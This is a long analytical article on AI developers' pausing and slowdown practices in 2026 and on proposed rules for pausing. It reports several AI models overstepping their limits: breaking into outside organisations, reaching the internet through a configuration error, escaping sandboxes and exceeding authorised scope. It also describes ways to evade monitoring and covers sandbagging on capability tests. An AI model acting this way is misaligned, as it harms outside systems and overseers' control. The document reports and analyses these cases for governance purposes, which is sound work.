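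Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues more fully that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

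Anthropic still has two conditional promises to delay, both for highly capable models. It defines these as models that can automate its research staff's work or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
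- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so. But outsiders can no longer point to a test result that obliges it to stop.

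Anthropic also changed its evaluation schedule and now publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks from its models and its precautions against them, every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, but it can keep using the model in the meantime. When a Risk Report needs outside review, the reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the company's leaders have approved the report.

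### OpenAI and safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the stricter requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

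Under an alarm system like Anthropic's in 2023, training continues unless a test raises concern, whereas under OpenAI's proposal it is paused until someone has made the argument for continuing. That argument also has to cover more than a test of a saved model can, since the model will change once training resumes. A developer would need to say how much more training the argument covers and prepare another before the run goes past that point.

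OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities appear at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company still assesses its own safety cases, and its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, under a board committee's oversight.

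### How often to stop

Frequent stops waste training time, and rare ones leave a dangerous model unnoticed for longer. A simple calculation, with made-up numbers, shows how to balance the two. Suppose a developer stops every t days for an evaluation, and each stop costs c days of training. The model crosses a danger threshold at a rate of h per day. On average, a crossing goes unnoticed for half the interval, or t/2 days. If each unnoticed day is as bad as losing L days of training, the average cost per day of training is

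c/t + hLt/2

As with the Young–Daly rule for checkpoints, the total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

t = √(2c/(hL))

With c = 1, h = 1/200 and L = 4, the best interval between stops is 10 days. Stops then take up 0.1 training days per day, and the loss from undetected danger is equivalent to another 0.1.

The interval depends heavily on L, which is a judgement about harm and can't come from engineering logs. Raising L from 4 to 16 halves the interval to five days. Anthropic's first policy similarly suggested that riskier models might need tests after every doubling of effective compute instead of every fourfold increase. Measuring the harm in training days may make no sense at all for an irreversible catastrophe.

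The formula also assumes that tests never miss a crossing. If each test catches a crossing with probability p, independently of the others, the average unnoticed time rises from t/2 to t(1/p − 1/2). At p = 1/2 this time triples, and the best interval falls from 10 days to about six. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because a weak method can miss the same ability every time. In that case the developer gains more from improving the test than from running it more often.

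c = 1 is optimistic for anything beyond automated tests. If training stops for a three-week evaluation, c is 21 and the best interval grows to about 46 days. The total overhead is then 0.92 training days for every day of training, which few developers would accept routinely.

### Testing a copy while training continues

Alternatively, the developer can give evaluators a saved copy of the model and continue training. This loses little training time, but the results describe an older version of the model. If the evaluation takes d days, a crossing goes unnoticed for t/2 + d days on average.

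If the same three-week evaluation uses compute worth one day of training, and the developer tests a copy every ten days, the total loss is 0.62 training days per day. This includes 0.2 as before and 0.42 for the three weeks spent waiting for each result. Stopping training during each evaluation loses more, at 0.92. The advantage of testing copies disappears when L reaches about 12, because the wait becomes too dangerous. This schedule also keeps about two evaluations under way at all times, so the developer needs enough evaluators for both.

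A decision about one particular stop is simpler. Each day of stopping costs a day of training. Each day of continuing costs L if the model is already over the threshold, which has some probability q. Stopping is worth it when

qL > 1

With L = 4, the developer should stop once it thinks the chance is above 25%, and with L = 100, a 1% chance is enough. A sensible routine is therefore to test copies while training continues and stop when a test raises q sharply. OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run in August, after preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities, fits this routine.

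Both comparisons assume that a stopped model is harmless, which requires containing it during the evaluation too. Monitoring can cover part of the gap between tests. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's system checks activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, using extra compute estimated at 20% of the inference compute it monitors. The system can catch a model trying to break out of a sandbox, but it may not reveal an ability the model hasn't had occasion to use.

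### When developers share an evaluator

METR and AISI each test models from several developers, and the models don't arrive at even intervals. METR lists eight assessment reports published between August 2024 and April 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The gaps between reports ranged from six to 93 days and averaged 34. These gaps are only a rough guide to how often developers need an evaluator, because they are based on publication dates and METR wrote the two DeepSeek reports without the company's involvement.

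Such unevenness causes long waits even when the evaluator has spare time. Suppose a single team handles one model at a time, an evaluation takes an average of S weeks, and a new submission arrives every A weeks on average. If arrivals and durations are both random (in the standard queueing sense of exponentially distributed times), the average time from submission to result is

W = S/(1 − S/A)

With S = 3 and A = 4, W is 12 weeks. The model waits for nine weeks and is evaluated for three, even though the team is idle a quarter of the time. The team can't use idle time to test models that don't exist yet, and when two models arrive together, one has to wait. W also rises quickly as idle time shrinks. If submissions arrive every three and a half weeks instead of every four, W is 21 weeks.

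| Arrangement (averages: three-week evaluation, one submission every four weeks) | Weeks from submission to result |
|---|---:|
| Random arrivals and durations | 12 |
| Random arrivals, every evaluation exactly three weeks | 7.5 |
| Submissions exactly four weeks apart, random durations | 6.6 |
| Submissions exactly four weeks apart, every evaluation exactly three weeks | 3 |
| Random arrivals and durations, two teams sharing one queue | 3.5 |

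Developers would rarely wait 12 weeks in practice. UK testing is voluntary, so a company can release its model untested or give evaluators only a few days with it. A shortage of evaluators may therefore lead to short or missing evaluations rather than a visible queue. Submissions could also cluster more than the formula assumes if companies rush to respond to one another's releases.

Staggering submissions removes much of the wait, but developers would have to agree on dates, or at least tell the evaluator their plans months ahead. That is hard because training schedules slip and release plans are commercially sensitive. Reserving slots requires less coordination, since each company deals only with the evaluator. A company that misses its slot leaves the evaluator's team idle or delays the next model, which is one reason to charge for slots.

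The three-week result in the table also depends on ending every evaluation on time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside a developer, finds that fixed periods make planning easier but leave evaluators more likely to run out of time. With a flexible period, they can debug a test and run it again before drawing conclusions. But extending one model's evaluation makes the next model wait longer, unless the evaluator keeps spare staff. In the example, adding a second team reduces the average to three and a half weeks, but both teams are idle more than 60% of the time.

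With early access, evaluators can do some of the work before the developer needs an answer. They can set up their tools on an intermediate version of the model, then test the final version more briefly. If that cut the final evaluation from three weeks to two, W would fall from 12 weeks to four. The gain would be smaller if the same team did the early work, because that would also use some of its capacity. Evaluators can also build on results for a similar model. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement partly because it had already assessed GPT-5 and believed that nothing critical to risk had changed in the new model's design or training incentives. Reusing results this way depends on the developer supplying good information about what changed.

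A team that stays with one developer can follow such changes as they happen, without setting up a new engagement for each model. It would also notice changes to internal systems between formal assessments, which a visiting team would miss. But evaluators who stay at one company are unavailable to others, so permanent teams could make other developers wait longer until more people learn to do the work.

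## The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks tie evaluations to compute, dates or releases, but few of the stops the two companies made in 2026 came at one of those points. Three of the stops followed incidents in which the companies' models broke into outside systems or reached the internet without permission. Several others followed worrying results from the companies' own tests.

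| Company | What stopped or moved | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Company judged it too dangerous for the public | February to June |
| OpenAI | RL on models meant for deployment | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | Early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August |
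| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of a frontier model | Unfinished testing and controls | Disclosed 30 November |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Misuse filters below standard | Until the filters improve |
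| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

### OpenAI's stops in August

OpenAI used its two-week RL pause for repairs. It also delayed its largest planned RL run until it had more evidence of alignment, while smaller runs continued. It set no numerical threshold for that evidence and decided for itself when it had enough.

OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the critical level. That finding affected who could use Astra but didn't keep the large run on hold. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the wider release began on 3 September.

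Lotz reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that it loses ground to competitors when it slows down. The company supplied the dates and the description of what stopped.

### Eleven days in September

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI responded with its broadest pause of the year. The Associated Press reported that the company would stop training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. In August, it had let evaluations continue.

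Some AI agents kept working, because OpenAI used teams of them to test its repairs. The agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw, in the common data-compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

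OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September. OpenAI released the statement on 23 October, 22 days after the restart.

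OpenAI had said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which again left the decision to the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined part of OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and reported on 22 October that they had found several vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The pilot also did not audit the September repairs.

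OpenAI didn't publish the cost of the pause, but Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate an upper bound. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and half of it goes to R&D, as in 2025, its R&D compute costs about $68 million a day. Leaving all its R&D compute idle for 11 days would waste about $750 million. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

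During this pause, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, OpenAI did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the year's clearest case of a test of a model's behaviour stopping a release.

### Anthropic's earlier stops

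Anthropic's longest hold of the year was on the release of Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, cites a statement by Amodei in October that Anthropic held the model back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to the same post, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos during the hold, on the day in April when Anthropic announced it.

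Anthropic's pauses that summer, like OpenAI's, followed break-ins. In July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up wrongly. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which models attempt tasks) for several weeks. Other training could continue. Halting the evaluations removed one source of danger but also interrupted the collection of evidence about what the models could do.

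By September, Anthropic was also giving a broader reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer and that companies had to slow their progress on capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he disclosed two more holds. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

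Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both disclosures but treats the six weeks as a delay to the release. In the essay, the six weeks apply to pretraining, and the release is on hold until the classifiers improve, which could take more or less than six weeks.

### The delay of pretraining

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided that the next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym quotes, and Anthropic may extend it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause, so no published threshold obliged it to wait.

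Anthropic used the time mainly for security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what Amodei reported:

- Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments.
- It is replacing outside software with its own, written partly by Claude.
- It is improving its RL environments and pretraining data to make models better aligned.
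- Before it uses a significant new training method, it assesses whether the method is safe and leaves the model easy to monitor.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The last figure shows a lot of activity, but not how much safer the company became, because this count doesn't reflect how serious the flaws were. Amodei said such numbers were typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

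He described the downside as lost time in the race. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the rise is poor evidence that the delay did the company little harm. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Investors had also had a chance to learn of the delay weeks earlier.

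That earlier disclosure is the best evidence that the delay was real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft. The company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the Tech Trenches post accepts that something was delayed, but it objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

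Even if Anthropic keeps to its dates, the six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI, because research and development continue in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

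Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer pause, and his figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. His estimate and Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial could both be right, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead over its rivals even if the first dangerous system appeared at nearly the same time.

### The 14-day wait

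Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can be used in research on upcoming models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company intends the wait as a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next.

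Safety work is exempt from the wait, and older models and human staff can continue capability research, so the wait slows the company down only to a limited extent. If a new model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor, the older model supports as much research in 14 days as the new one would in 14/1.2, or about 11.7 days, and the company loses about 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed, the loss is seven days. The wait has little effect while each model is a modest improvement, but it matters more if models start to do most of the research.

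Lifland expects the wait to have more effect than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, he estimates that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These are medians of wide distributions. He also values the chance to practise the method. Amodei may lengthen the wait over time, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends.

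Several terms still need definitions, including "advances the frontier". A developer can improve a model through many small updates, none of which looks like a new frontier model. When Lifland modelled the longer wait, he assumed it covered every incremental improvement, and he called this assumption generous.

Another question is when training ends. RL can continue for a long time after pretraining, and developers save usable checkpoints throughout. If the 14 days start only when Anthropic declares training complete, an earlier checkpoint might help with capability research before the wait begins. A strict version of the wait would cover those checkpoints too.

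The boundary between safety and capability research is also unclear. A tool that finds errors in training code could make a model safer and speed up development of the next one. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests in the essay that an evaluator could judge such cases, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14-day wait, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. Without such a record, the wait depends on how the company classifies its own work.

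### The continuing cost of monitoring

Pauses are temporary, but some safety work uses compute every day. OpenAI's new monitoring is estimated to add 20% to the cost of the inference it covers, or $200 million for every $1 billion spent.

Each unit of monitored inference takes 1.2 units of compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run about 83% as much inference as it could without monitoring. Over a year, it would lose the equivalent of about 61 days of unmonitored inference. By comparison, OpenAI's two training pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, total 25 days.

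The comparison is rough, because the pauses stopped training, while monitoring takes compute from inference. Monitoring also adds cost only to the part of the company's inference that is monitored. But a rival that skips monitoring saves this money even in months when nobody pauses.

### Whether rivals slowed down

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began and ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while its own pretraining was on hold. Because models are trained before they are released, a company could have slowed its current training without any visible change in its launches.

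METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. According to Tech Trenches, the range was 1.3 to 3 times, and about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The comparison covers a whole year, so it can't isolate the effect of a pause of a few weeks, but it does show that the company was developing AI much faster in the year of its pauses than in the year before.

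Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They set no numerical threshold or timeline and announced no matching delay.

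OpenAI's pauses had their own triggers. Nothing in their timing suggests that either company paused because the other had, although each may have found it easier to pause when the other was also having trouble.

### Where the compute went

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much compute its pauses freed or what the chips did instead. OpenAI's August hold and Anthropic's pretraining delay both left other research running, so their chips probably stayed in use. OpenAI's September pause is the most likely of the three to have left some chips idle, because it stopped training and internal inference together. But OpenAI still needed compute for the agents that attacked its defences, and it could have moved more compute to customers.

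The information about staff is better. Anthropic is moving some of its senior technical leaders, among other staff, to safety and security, which is a real loss to capability research if the moves last. But the moves don't show how much compute those people received, and a safety researcher without compute can't run many experiments on a frontier model.

### Whether any result changed a decision

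Some test results changed what the companies did. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it exceeded its authorised scope, and Anthropic held back new models because its classifiers were not good enough. After OpenAI's agents found ways out of its sandboxes in September, the company repaired those weaknesses before it restarted training, so the tests helped determine when the pause could end.

These results affected when a model could be released, who could use it and what had to be fixed first. For the pretraining delay, Anthropic has described a standard it didn't meet, but outsiders have no test score to compare with that standard, so they can't tell how far short the company fell or how to recognise success in January. An extension in January would be some evidence that the condition is real, especially if Anthropic explained which requirement it had missed.

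### The critics' reading and the companies' reply

Some critics see the pauses as strategy. The Tech Trenches post points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches or financing events. For instance, the company listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The post's author says he can't prove that anyone timed the warnings. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic launched models so often in 2026 that it would have had trouble finding a quiet week for an announcement. His stronger point is that Anthropic has control, since it set the dates and also decides when it is satisfied.

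Others suspect that a pause may involve little sacrifice because the compute was needed elsewhere. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post who doubted Anthropic's delay had this in mind. Another commenter pointed out that the delay came with other sacrifices, such as moving researchers away from capability work. A third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The last two points make outright deception less likely, but they don't settle whether the gap in pretraining would have happened anyway.

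Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He hopes its example will push competitors to adopt similar practices, and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would reach that conclusion and then act on it. Amodei himself argues that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

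Anthropic already has outsiders who could check some of its claims. Johnson lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators embedded in the company with "employee-like access". thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. To check the pretraining delay, an evaluator would need the original plan, the actual start date and the cluster logs for the weeks between.

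## Rules proposed for pausing and slowing development

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and when they had done enough to resume. Several researchers and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed rules that would give part of that decision to someone else. Some of these rules would stop training outright, while others would limit how a company divides its compute, which models it may use for research, or how much risk it may run. Under each one, developers could follow the wording and still do much of what the rule was meant to prevent. No government has tried any of these limits, so it is not known how well they would work.

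### Coordinated pausing

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month stop whatever the tests showed. Six months later, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI tied pauses to test results instead. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
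3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The pause would cover deployment and training, including fine-tuning. Developers would also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Restricting access would burden users the most, and it can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

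Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, from voluntary to legally required.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract, with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor |
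| Required pausing | Law, with fines | A regulator, on the auditor's advice |

They thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and they eventually wanted legal requirements. The 2026 stops resemble the voluntary version without its third step, because each company stopped for its own reasons.

The pausing agreement may break antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. A mutual auditor could reduce the legal risk, because each developer would sign its own contract and hear about failed tests from the auditor, without discussing its plans with rivals. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust lawyers, left open whether this would be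 enough. The problem remained in September 2026, when Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A developer could get around the scheme by training its models to pass the tests. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping their questions private. A developer could also submit one version of a model and release another. OpenAI's documentation showed that outside evaluators tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one it released. During a pause, a company could keep improving its methods on small models and then apply them at once when large runs resumed, producing a sudden jump in capability. If the only penalty for breaking the rules is a contractual fine, a company could choose to break them and pay the fine.

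A leading developer could trigger a pause to hold rivals back, and one that had fallen behind could do so to catch up. To guard against this, Alaga and Schuett suggested transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. But they did not define what counts as failing an evaluation, or which models are "similar" enough to stop, and those definitions would determine how often the scheme applied and to whom.

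### Sending all compute to customers

In August 2026, after employees of the AI companies published their letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for the US government. Its staff had worked on them for about a week and called them tentative. The staff recommended starting with the simplest option and moving to better but more demanding ones as the government became able to enforce them.

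The simplest proposed rule is a temporary pause during which every frontier company must use all of its compute to run existing models for customers. That leaves no compute for training, experiments or AI agents doing research. The rule is easy to audit because no one has to judge what any piece of research is for. The pause would end when the government had one of the other options ready.

Companies could prepare for a pause by generating large amounts of training data, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently during it. Both would help the companies move faster afterwards.

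Taken literally, the rule would also stop most safety evaluation, because a developer that tests its own model is using compute internally. Outside evaluators could buy access as customers, but only to released models with their safeguards on, so they would learn nothing about an unreleased prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project would like to leave some compute for safety work during the pause, but says this would make the rule harder to enforce.

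### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A less drastic rule would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

For OpenAI, this would be a very large cut. On Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet at the end of 2025, R&D used the equivalent of 850,000 H100 chips, half of the total. At 5%, capability research would get 85,000. But that allowance would grow with the fleet. If the fleet grew tenfold, 5% would equal 850,000 chips, so the government would have to keep tightening the shares to hold capability research down.

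The AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the shares according to how capable the companies' internal models are. It suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks, and adding some private tests. A company might make its models underperform in those tests. Auditors could check for this by training the models further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

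The customer share requirement also has loopholes. A partner company could buy inference, use it to produce training data and sell the data to the developer. The developer could also train on records of its customers' use. The proposal therefore bans developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on records of customers' use. Two developers could still meet their 70% minimums by selling each other inference for research. The ban on buying data would prevent this only if it also covered code and plans for experiments.

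Minimum shares would be hardest on new companies. A laboratory that has not released a product has no customers to use 70% of its chips, so it would have to leave them idle or rent them out. An established company could meet the minimum by serving the customers it already has, perhaps at lower prices. The rule would therefore protect established companies from competition unless new ones were exempt.

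### Why the safety research has to be public

The line between safety research and capability research is unclear, which would make the minimum for safety research hard for a regulator to enforce, just as it complicates Anthropic's 14-day wait. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to behave, makes models both safer and more useful. The developer also knows much more about its own work than the regulator does, and has a strong incentive to describe a profitable experiment as a safety experiment.

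The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish all the research they do with this compute. A company that used it for capability research would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published everything, which is easier than judging the research's purpose. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

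A company that publishes a capability result, such as a better training method, gives up its competitive advantage, but every developer can then use the result, including those in China. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities. The government would raise the minimum to about 25% only if the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress.

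The publication requirement could also make safety research less useful. Researchers learn most about a frontier model by working with the real code and training methods, but a company won't use those in experiments it has to publish in full. The proposal exempts some material from publication, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers ask auditors for more exemptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress was still published, but each exemption would require some of the judgement that the publication requirement was meant to avoid.

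Some safety results are dangerous to publish, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help design a virus. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to stop publishing related research when a model failed its tests, so that nobody else could quickly build a similar model. A publication rule would need an exception for such cases, and a company could try to use that exception to withhold other results.

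Alternatively, auditors could judge whether the work is safety research and estimate how much any resulting capability insights would benefit the company. The AI Futures Project considers this a competitive option. It would let researchers work with secret code, but the auditors would need a lot of expertise.

### Using only older models for AI research

The government could limit which models a company uses for AI research instead of limiting compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It recommends either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

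Each model would have its own waiting period, so the rule would have no general end date. During the wait, the company could release the model to customers, and the public might use it before the company's own AI researchers did. People outside the company would have time to respond to the model's abilities before it helped to build a stronger one. The wait would also delay any chance for the model to sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims.

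The rule has more effect when AI is improving quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the newest model can handle tasks almost five times as long as a nine-month-old model can. If the length doubles every two months, the newest model can handle tasks more than twenty times as long. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept the rule because they expect it to be a small burden.

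Auditors would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research. A developer might use its newest model to improve a general programming tool for customers, then give the tool to its researchers. If safety work were exempt, it might also describe capability work as safety work. The AI Futures Project would prefer exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. It also suggests combining the rule with a minimum for published safety research and a ban on using AI for safety research on the company's other compute.

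Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to study a shorter version of the rule, in which companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research. They estimated that this would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because companies could keep using slightly older models. The total exceeds 60 days because the delays add up over several models, but it is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from slowing down.

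### A limit on risk

The most ambitious of the four options limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely a company was to cause an existential catastrophe over an upcoming period. The government would combine their estimates in a weighted average, using the same weights for every company, and set a maximum risk, such as 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project derived the 1% from an example. In this example, getting from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything would take 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control. If the rule could lower this chance to 40% without letting China overtake the United States, and there were three frontier companies, each could run a risk of roughly 1% a month.

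This can be checked with a simple formula. If *k* companies each run a constant, independent monthly risk *r* for *n* months, the total chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − r)^(kn)

With three companies at 1% a month, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months and 58% a year later. A monthly limit therefore has to be stricter if the dangerous period lasts longer. To keep the total at 40% over 29 months, each company's limit would have to be about 0.6%. Without that adjustment, slowing down could lengthen the dangerous period without making any month of it safer.

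The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a 1% risk per month is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. Yet the project thinks companies might struggle to keep the risk down to even 1% a month while AI is advancing very fast.

A risk limit has the advantage that companies can meet it by making development safer, not only by slowing it. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, a risk limit would give the company a reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem, whereas a compute limit would only slow the next stage of development. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to choose methods that cost more but make models easier to monitor. It would matter most late in development, when the danger is greatest, while constant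 compute shares add most of the extra time earlier, when models are less capable.

But nobody can measure this risk the way auditors can count chips. METR's existing assessment of frontier companies gives no numerical estimate. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and could focus on precautions that lower next month's estimate while neglecting research that takes years. The project also warns that a poorly run version could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game.

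The rule would also be easier for a government to misuse. A 70% minimum applies equally to every company, and an official who overlooks a breach leaves evidence that others can check. A risk estimate depends on judgement, so a government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked, and the company would have trouble proving that the assessors were biased.

### How much room the United States has

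Any American slowdown gives Chinese developers time to catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated this concern. They expected pauses to be too short to matter and thought export controls would keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. They also thought Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier language models because those companies feared their government's reaction. That last argument is less convincing now. According to WPXI, Amodei thinks US companies are now rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

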